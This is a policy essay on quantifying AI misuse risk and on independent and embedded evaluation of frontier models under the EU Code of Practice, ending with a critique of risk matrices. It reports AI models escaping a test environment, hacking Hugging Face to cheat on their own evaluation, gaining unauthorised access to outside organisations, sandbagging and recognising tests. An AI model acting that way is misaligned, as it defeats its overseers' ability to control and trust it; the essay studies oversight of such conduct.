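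The 15% is the chance that the *expected*, or average, yearly damage exceeds EUR 40m, because all the randomness in the simulation that Murray and colleagues describe comes from the experts' uncertainty about the quantities, and none from the luck of a particular year. This is not the chance that next year's damage will exceed EUR 40m, although the paper offers the method as a way to support that kind of claim. The difference is small for frequent crimes but large for catastrophes, because a 1% yearly chance of losing EUR 1 billion has the same average as a steady loss of EUR 10m a year.

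### Nine cyber scenarios

The same group used the method to build risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoices. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage by a leading state. The team described the steps of each attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, and measured all harm in US dollars.

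They used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and the AI model has to find, exploit or repair each flaw. The team compared three scenarios: one without useful AI, one with the best AI of October 2025, and one with an AI that can solve every benchmark task they used. The best models in October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

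Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as five experts with different professional profiles, so most of the results are a language model's estimates of the risk from language models. A human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the phishing one. It was higher still with an AI that solved everything. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a higher success rate or greater damage per attack, but never from more attempts per attacker. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, which matters because many company thresholds focus on the help a model gives to people with little skill.

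The team also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. It found no clear signs of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking large firms hardly changed. For electricity networks, more attackers turned to large targets, but successful attacks on large targets grew less than successful attacks on small ones.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage was lower with the AI of 2025 than in the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for damage runs from EUR 0.1m to EUR 3m with a most likely value of EUR 0.5m, giving a mean of EUR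 0.85m. An estimate with AI of EUR 0.3m to EUR 0.9m, with a most likely value of EUR 0.6m, has a mean of only EUR 0.6m. At least part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

The uncertainty was wide and grew with the AI's ability. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans' results were so lopsided that the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, because a minority of very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected damage.

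The paper rightly advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but says the results can still show directions and priorities, such as which steps of an attack deserve more tests. These priorities depend on the scenario. Five of the 14 tactics, including getting into a network and moving through it, contributed more than the rest, but a tactic that mattered greatly in one scenario could contribute nothing in another.

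The study also became outdated quickly. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The results for an AI that solves every task are probably now a better guide than those for the "state of the art" of 2025. The team estimated both levels, so readers can switch from one to the other without waiting for a new study, which the method was partly designed to allow.

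### Bayesian networks for thresholds

Jackson and colleagues ask how likely it is that AI-enabled attacks, taken together, have exceeded what society should tolerate, and they want to update the answer whenever new evidence arrives. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

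A three-node network shows how this works (the numbers are again invented). The first node is whether a new model can write phishing messages as well as an expert, which the analyst thinks is 30% likely. The second is whether the targets' defences are strong or weak, with a 50% chance of each. Both point to a third node, whether losses from phishing will exceed an agreed limit this year.

| Model writes expert-level phishing | Targets' defences | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
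|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 40% |
| Yes | Strong | 20% |
| No | Weak | 10% |
| No | Strong | 5% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an overall chance of about 14%. If an evaluation shows beyond doubt that the model can write such messages, only the first two rows remain, and the chance rises to 30%. If a survey then finds that defences are strong, the chance falls to 20%. A provider that had promised to delay release if the chance exceeded 25% would have to delay after the evaluation but could go ahead after the survey.

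The network also works backwards, from outcomes to causes. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the model or the defences but learns that losses exceeded the limit. The probability that the model writes expert-level phishing then rises from 30% to 63%, because the first two rows account for 9 of the 14.25 percentage points. An investigator could use this to trace a bad year to its likely causes, and a policymaker could change one node at a time to see which defence would reduce the risk most.

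Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. They argue that Bayesian networks suit fields with little data because they can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and they cite uses in shipping, where collisions are rare, and in chemical plants, where one fire can set off others. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, in the sixth step of their method, so the two proposals share much of their mathematics. However, Murray and colleagues model one kind of attack in detail and ask what it costs, whereas Jackson and colleagues include defences and the wider environment in their network and ask whether society has reached a limit.

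*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out the limits of both proposals. The lead authors of both proposals helped write it, so the criticism comes from people who want the methods to succeed. One limit is that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a circle. In reality, attacks lead companies to improve their defences, and better defences change the attacks. An analyst can represent this by giving each year its own set of nodes, but the network then becomes several times larger.

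The size of the tables is itself a problem, because they grow exponentially. A node that depends on two yes-or-no questions needs four rows. One that depends on ten needs 1,024, or more than a million if each question has four possible answers. Somebody has to find a defensible number for every row or a rule for filling it in. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with fairly small networks for a few of the most important thresholds. They also accept that a network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which is for society to decide. In aviation, a regulator made that decision, but the Code leaves it to the provider for general-purpose AI.

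### Failures that nobody has listed

Jackson and colleagues point out that calculation works in aerospace and nuclear power because engineers know a machine's parts and what each is supposed to do, so analysts can list the ways it might fail. Nobody can make such a list for a model that does thousands of different tasks in settings its developer has never seen. Attackers make this harder because they look for whatever the analyst has overlooked.

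The nine cyber scenarios have obvious gaps. None involves a worm, a self-spreading program like those that caused the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* presents a separate risk model for attackers who use AI to develop worms.

Murray and colleagues reply that they look only twelve months ahead, and that wholly new kinds of attack will probably cause a small part of the damage in that time. Many at the workshop preferred to treat such estimates as lower bounds. This is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with aviation. A lower bound above the acceptable level shows that the risk is too high, but one below that level doesn't show whether the model is safe, which is when the provider would want to release it. Capability tests have the opposite strength, because a model's clear failure can show that it is below a threshold even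 if the analyst missed some scenarios.

Readers also cannot safely treat the cyber figures as lower bounds. The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders add no new measures in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while omitting some scenarios lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Rare disasters are another gap. Experts who give a range for the average damage tend to leave out the one attack in a thousand that does more damage than all the others combined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, and advise modelling them separately. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to serve the Code, because these are the harms that most concern its drafters.

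### Missing baselines

To estimate how much harm a model adds, an analyst must know how much would occur without it. Criminals do not publish their failures, and victims often conceal successful attacks to protect their reputation. There are almost no figures on how often a particular step in an attack succeeds for a given type of attacker and target. Companies that sell security products publish many of the available statistics, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these companies may exaggerate a threat to increase demand.

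Murray and colleagues took most of their baseline figures from the last two or three years, assuming that few attackers were getting much out of AI then. That was reasonable in 2025, because in May 2024 GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of Cybench. But as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, often invisibly, there will be no recent figures for attacks made without it. The workshop concluded that the only way to measure the difference AI makes may then be to recruit people and compare how they do with and without a model.

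Very few biological weapons attacks are on record. Murray and colleagues note that this absence is some evidence, because it sets an upper limit on the baseline. For example, if a certain kind of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing none in thirty years, so the true rate is probably lower. But it could be anywhere below 10%, and thirty years without an attack, before capable AI existed, are weak evidence about the risk in the next year.

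The modellers' better argument is that comparisons can still be right when the baseline is wrong. If the worked example has 200 criminal groups instead of 100, and AI still increases their number by a fifth, the damage is EUR 16m without AI and EUR 36m with it. Both figures have doubled, but the ratio is still 2.25 and the last step is still the bottleneck. An analyst can therefore learn where AI makes the most difference, and which defence to strengthen, from data that would be useless for checking whether damage exceeds a limit set in euros.

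### Assumed independence

The hydraulic systems in the first example passed because their failures were unrelated. If a fire can destroy both once in 100 million hours, the aircraft fails ten times as often as the rule allows, no matter how reliable each system is. Such connections are common in AI risk. A model that is good at writing malicious programs is probably also good at hiding them, so an attacker who gets help with one step will tend to get help with the next.

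Ignoring such connections can lead to large errors. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the skilled attackers get through all three steps 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall chance of success is about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

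Murray and colleagues address this version of the problem by asking the experts how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. An attacker who has passed the first step in this example is probably skilled, so the correct estimates are 82% for the second step and 89% for the third. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives the correct result. The method therefore does not assume that the steps are independent, provided that the experts do reason this way, which is hard for ten steps in a row.

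The formula also leaves out other connections. For example, the cyber risk models leave out the fact that more people will attempt an attack that is likely to succeed. A bigger omission is that if the evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly, every estimate in every scenario is too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if an analyst included it.

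An analyst could try to estimate each connection between parameters, but the number of connections grows quickly. Five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45, and the analyst would need a correlation for each pair that nobody has measured. Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that simple risk models have a strong practical advantage, and that including the connections may sometimes add more uncertainty than it removes. Many workshop participants also doubted that very detailed risk models were worth building while the data are so poor.

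Someone who describes a risk as "low" faces the same difficulties. They too have had to imagine some scenarios and overlook others, guess at a baseline, and decide whether the steps of an attack are correlated, but they haven't stated their assumptions. This is the modellers' best reply to their critics, and it is a good one, but it is a stronger argument for writing down the assumptions than for believing the total risk estimate. An analyst can write down assumptions without attaching a number to every step, and Murray and colleagues agree that mapping out the scenarios is valuable before anyone quantifies them.

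### What the modellers have not settled

The hardest open question is how to tell whether a risk model is right. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to prevent have not happened. The workshop suggested checking parts of a risk model instead. For example, if a risk model implies that novices will complete a hacking task twice as often with a certain AI model, researchers can test this experimentally.

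Murray and colleagues have made at least one testable prediction. One of their risk models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out more attacks combining data theft with encryption, and the increase should be large enough for security firms to notice. The evidence will still be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminal habits are changing at the same time, and a rise in attacks may have other causes.

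Workshop participants also did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, how many scenarios are enough, or how often to update the numbers. Most wanted updates after events such as the release of a much more capable model, as well as on a fixed schedule. They came closer to agreeing that the field needs several risk models of the same danger, as climate science and epidemiology have. Two teams might estimate the yearly damage at EUR 5m and EUR 50m and still agree on which of three defences would reduce it most. That agreement would be a reason to fund the defence, but with estimates so far apart, neither total should settle whether to release the model. Some analysts would sort risks into broad bands instead of using exact figures.

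Whoever builds a risk model chooses the scenarios, baseline and experts, and could reach almost any total by choosing carefully, so the decision about who should build it is partly a question of trust. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic version and outside evaluators to challenge it with information of their own. They objected to the same organisation advising a developer and later auditing its work. Publishing every calculation would make cheating harder, but a detailed account of which steps stop most attackers could also help an attacker. The workshop therefore favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping the sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

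## The case for checking by independent evaluators

A provider might report a 2% chance of catastrophe, or report that its model falls below a capability threshold. The public learns little from either claim if nobody else can see how the provider reached it. Advocates of independent evaluation argue that such claims deserve trust only when people with no stake in the release can check them. Outsiders can check both kinds of claim, so advocates need not choose between thresholds and probability estimates.

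### The conflict of interest

A company that delays a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. If it releases a dangerous one, most of the harm falls on other people. Its staff can be honest and still lean towards release, because they choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, what score should worry them, and which odd results to discount.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter when analysts choose a method after seeing the results. Suppose there are five defensible ways to analyse an ambiguous test, and each has an independent 30% chance of placing a dangerous model below the threshold. An analyst who commits to one method in advance will clear the model 30% of the time. If the analyst instead tries the methods in turn until one clears the model, the chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and the analyst may sincerely believe in the method that worked.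 The published report presents one reasonable analysis in either case, so its readers cannot tell which approach was used, but an evaluator who has all five results can.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues count conflict of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote reported by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

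The industry accepts a weaker version of the argument. Leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. But it recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when it is appropriate.

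### Who pays the auditor

Hiring an outside firm does not remove the conflict of interest, as pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show. The state required certain factories to have their emissions audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For about half of them, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditor at random, paid the fee from a common fund, sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year rewarded auditors for accuracy.

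Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% actually did. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

The economists changed several things together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. But the auditors came from outside the factory under both systems, and the economists changed who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

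### What the Code counts as independent

Under the Code, an independent external evaluator can be a person or an organisation. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

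Samwald and colleagues do not forbid the provider from choosing or paying the evaluator. An evaluator that depended on one client for its income would presumably fail the test. One with five clients might pass, but it would still want all five to hire it again. The Gujarat auditors were in roughly the same position.

The evaluator must also have significant expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and sound information security, and it must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests signs of expertise such as a relevant PhD, a published and widely used test, or three years of work in the field.

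A provider must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The second applies if the provider looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The provider must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. It may then proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

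A provider could abuse the second exception by offering so little time or access that no evaluator accepts. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty the provider must then add. But it must justify the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask what terms the provider offered.

### Before release and after it

Two parts of the Code, both numbered 3.5, deal with outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 covers evaluation during the full assessment, mainly before release, while Measure 3.5 covers research on a model already on the market.

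| | Appendix 3.5 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To inform the decision on whether the risk is acceptable | To find out whether that decision still holds |
| Selection | The provider appoints an evaluator and explains its choice | Evaluators apply, and the provider publishes its criteria |
| Terms | Adequate access, information, time and resources | Free access to the model |
| Publication | The evaluator controls its findings, within confidentiality agreements | The provider can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most |
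| Retaliation | No specific protection | No legal or technical retaliation, on certain conditions |

Before release, the evaluators should get the same kinds of support as the provider's own team. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations; this is separate from the 20 days for the public call. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

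After release, the ban on retaliation bars a provider from suing researchers or cutting off their accounts over what they test or publish. In return, researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. That procedure may delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the details would materially increase the risk.

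A delay of thirty business days, or six weeks, is short for academic publishing but long for this industry. If researchers had reported a fault to Anthropic on 1 September 2026, the day it released Claude Mythos 5.1, the company could have kept them from publishing until 13 October, three weeks after Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

The firmer protections apply only after release, which is odd because a company has most reason to silence an evaluator who finds a serious problem the week before a launch. That evaluator has to negotiate its protection by contract. The provider must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced its decision, but the evaluator has no veto.

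### Scoring the evaluators

Each provider currently judges whether its evaluators are qualified and independent. The AI Office wants a common standard, and in June 2026 it used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to invite experts to help develop one. It chose 20 organisations for their experience of evaluating systemic risk or the quality of their governance work, and 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July.

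At a workshop, the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, participants received the system well but raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring, and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The workshop did not produce a binding standard. The Office responded to participants in a written report, which gives its current views and may change as the field develops.

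Financial independence will probably be the hardest criterion to score. People usually learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them, so a strict rule would exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators, while a loose one would repeat the mistake made in Gujarat.

### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much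 earlier in development.

Apollo, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons for starting independent evaluation sooner. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testers cannot assess these by questioning the model. A late test is also harder to trust because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

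Apollo and others propose embedded evaluation as a remedy. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a second workshop defines it as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Embedded evaluators might have made a difference at OpenAI. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, reports that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. An evaluator could have objected, and told somebody if the company ignored the objection.

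Several heads of frontier companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. Within days, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and not to be owned by frontier companies, do other significant business with them, or receive payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to host several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff. The conditions are sensible, but they would still let the company choose its evaluators, as the Code does.

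OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people to work inside the company for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo can also tell the public the conditions it worked under and what it was unable to do.

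In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but pointed out that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. Altman promised employee-level access, whereas Apollo's team will have access within agreed limits. Apollo also previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test its methods for preventing deception. That work gives the team useful knowledge of the company, but it may also make the team slower to conclude that those methods have failed.

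All of this is voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law should require it. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to finish their work. Companies could not drop these commitments when they became inconvenient, because they would be legal duties. Anthropic could bear the cost of these rules more easily than a small competitor.

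The AI Office plans to discuss the practical details at its second workshop, online in January 2027. It asks whether embedded evaluators should see training data, logs of internal use and models that the company never intends to sell. It also asks whether they should stay permanently or come for fixed periods, and who settles disputes over what they may examine. Other questions are when a provider may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should then say if the missing material affects its conclusions. The Office also raises whether to rotate individual evaluators and impose cooling-off periods. Rotation seems wise, since people who spend a year alongside a team can come to share its view of what is normal.

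### The AI Office's own powers

A regulator can examine a model without the provider's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, require access to models and evaluate them. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

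Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf (SpringLex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). This is the closest EU law comes to the Gujarat reform, because a public authority chooses the evaluator.

The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If it put six people on each question for four months, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI, the whole unit could study only six questions at a time. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

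The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Some accounts say 29 August, but Huxiu reports that this was the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, which rules out the later date.

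Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft and monitor their use. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but some reports wrongly give that number for the safety questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

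In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered after the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In Anthropic's case, a recent model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

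Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market and OpenAI was still testing its models when they escaped. If the Act does not cover the incidents, the AI Office's powers are weakest during development, when embedded evaluators would be most useful.

### Government institutes, private evaluators and academics

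| | Funding | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxes | No commercial tie to the provider, though ministers may want its investment | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons, but often need the provider's consent to test before release |
| Private evaluators | Donations, grants and contracts, sometimes with the companies they test | Free from government, but may depend on a company inviting them back | Can work inside a company for months, but only at a few companies |
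| Academics | Universities and research grants | Usually free to publish what they find | Many researchers, mostly limited to models already on the market |

The work could be divided among government institutes, private evaluators and academics. Government institutes are best placed to judge whether a model reveals something dangerous about a nuclear or biological weapon, since they can compare its answers with classified information. Private evaluators have the staff for long assignments inside a company. Academics can repeat other people's tests, and the free access under Measure 3.5 should help them most, because few universities can pay for large-scale testing of a frontier model.

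Who wrote the test matters as well as who runs it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes unclear. A university team that repeats a company's own benchmark can find out whether the company reported its score correctly, but repeating it won't show that the benchmark was too easy or left out the dangerous skill.

### Objections

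Critics say there are too few people who can do this work. Twenty organisations filled the places at the AI Office's first workshop, and a biologist who can assess a virus design cannot assess an attack on a power grid. Governments are trying to train more evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, teaches newcomers to run automated tests, in which a program grades the model's answers. This is a practical start, but it will not produce many experts in virology. The shortage is a good reason to concentrate outside evaluators on the most capable models, and the Code's exception for similarly safe models already helps with this.

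Evaluators could also leak a provider's secrets or a way to bypass its safeguards. The Code lets the provider require confidentiality and information security, and evaluators can work on the provider's premises or hardware. These measures cannot eliminate the risk. But the provider already accepts the same risk with its employees and contractors, and a few evaluators add little to it.

Delay is a more serious drawback. Twenty business days is longer than the gap between Anthropic's two September releases. If evaluators began only when a model was finished, they would hold up every launch. Embedding evaluators in the company makes outside checks faster as well as deeper, because the evaluators can do much of the work during training.

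Advocates have not yet answered the objection that evaluators depend on the provider's goodwill. The provider picks them, negotiates what they may see and decides whether to invite them back. OpenAI's agreements in November offered less than its chief executive had promised in September, and nobody could hold the company to the promise. The AI Office's questions about evaluators' access put some pressure on providers. A law would address the problem directly if it had a public body assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund to which all providers contributed. Neither the Code nor the AI Act requires this.

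Finally, an outside evaluation can make a company look safer than it is. A provider can announce that independent experts tested its model even if they had only a few days and an ordinary chat window. Gujarat's old audits did similar harm by giving the regulator reports that factories over the limit had complied. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

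Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report the results publicly. "We searched four months of internal logs for attempts to disable monitoring and found none" (an invented example) is less reassuring than "independently approved", but readers can see what it covers and leaves out. An evaluation published without the evaluators' terms of access deserves little more trust than the company's own claims.

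## Whether risk scores and matrices rank risks correctly

Under the Code, a provider can report its risk estimate as a single score or as a position on a matrix. Organisations in many industries use these formats to decide which risks to deal with first. But both formats sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one, even when the provider is honest and its outside evaluator is competent.

### How analysts build a score and a matrix

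To build a score, an analyst divides likelihood into a few numbered categories, such as "unlikely" (1), "possible" (2) and "likely" (3), and does the same for severity. The score of a risk is its likelihood number multiplied by its severity number.

A matrix shows the same categories as a grid, with likelihood increasing from bottom to top and severity from left to right. Designers usually colour the cells green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green generally means that the organisation can tolerate the hazard, and red means that it cannot. Yellow means that the organisation should reduce the risk as far as practicable before deciding whether to tolerate it.

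Stelling and colleagues quote an AI company's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Severity is the sum of how long the hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins, and observability depends on how easily people can detect and predict it. The reviewers gave the company 0% for defining its method precisely, because it does not explain how it arrives at the formula's inputs.

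The formula also has no term for how many people the hazard harms. If each of its three factors runs from 1 to 4, a hazard in the lowest likelihood category can score at most 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous and impossible to detect. A frequent hazard with a 3 for severity and a 2 for observability would score 24.

### Why multiplying category numbers is unsound

Category numbers show the order of the categories but not how far apart they are. Severity 3 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily one and a half times as bad. Multiplying the numbers makes sense only if the ratios between them mean something.

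Suppose a risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 3 scores 3, and a risk with 2 for both scores 4. If the severity categories are instead numbered 1, 2 and 10, which keeps them in the same order, the first risk scores 10 and the second still scores 4. The ranking reverses although neither risk has changed. Both sets of numbers are equally correct, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

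The following example uses invented risks and defines the categories with numbers to show how large the errors can be. The likelihood bands are under 1% a year, 1–10%, and over 10%. The severity bands are EUR 10–100m, EUR 100m–1bn, and over EUR 1bn.

| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 11% | EUR 110m | 3 × 2 = 6 | EUR 12.1m |
| Data theft | 9% | EUR 900m | 2 × 2 = 4 | EUR 81m |
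| Invoice fraud | 1.1% | EUR 110m | 2 × 2 = 4 | EUR 1.2m |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.9% | EUR 20bn | 1 × 3 = 3 | EUR 180m |

Data theft and invoice fraud are in the same cell of the matrix, although the expected loss from data theft is about 67 times as large. The power grid attack has the lowest score but the highest expected loss, about 15 times that of ransomware, which has the highest score. A provider that funded safeguards from the highest score to the lowest would fund protection against the power grid attack last.

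### Cox's results

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

A two-by-two matrix shows why the share is so small. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. Risks that are high on both scales are rated high, those that are low on both are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. If the size of a risk is its likelihood times its severity, every high risk is larger than 0.25 and every low risk is smaller, so the matrix always ranks a high risk and a low one correctly. But if risks are spread evenly over the grid, only 12.5% of pairs consist of one high and one low risk.

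In another 37.5% of pairs, both risks have the same rating, so the user has to guess which is larger. The remaining half pair a medium risk with a low or high one. A medium risk can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so it may be smaller than the low risk or larger than the high one. The matrix often ranks these pairs correctly, but the user cannot tell which ones.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example in a general form. They use the same two-by-two matrix and assume that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity, so the size of each risk is severity × (0.75 − severity).

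| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Size of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

The risk is largest at a severity of 0.375 and falls to 0.125 at severities of 0.25 and 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, so the rating is low. Outside that range, either likelihood or severity exceeds 0.5, so the rating is medium, but the risk is less than 0.125. Every risk rated medium is therefore smaller than every risk rated low.

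Anyone who trusts these ratings will get every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong. If the risks are spread evenly by severity, a third rate as low and two thirds as medium, so four pairs in nine have different ratings. A user who follows the matrix for those pairs and guesses for the rest will be right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on every pair.

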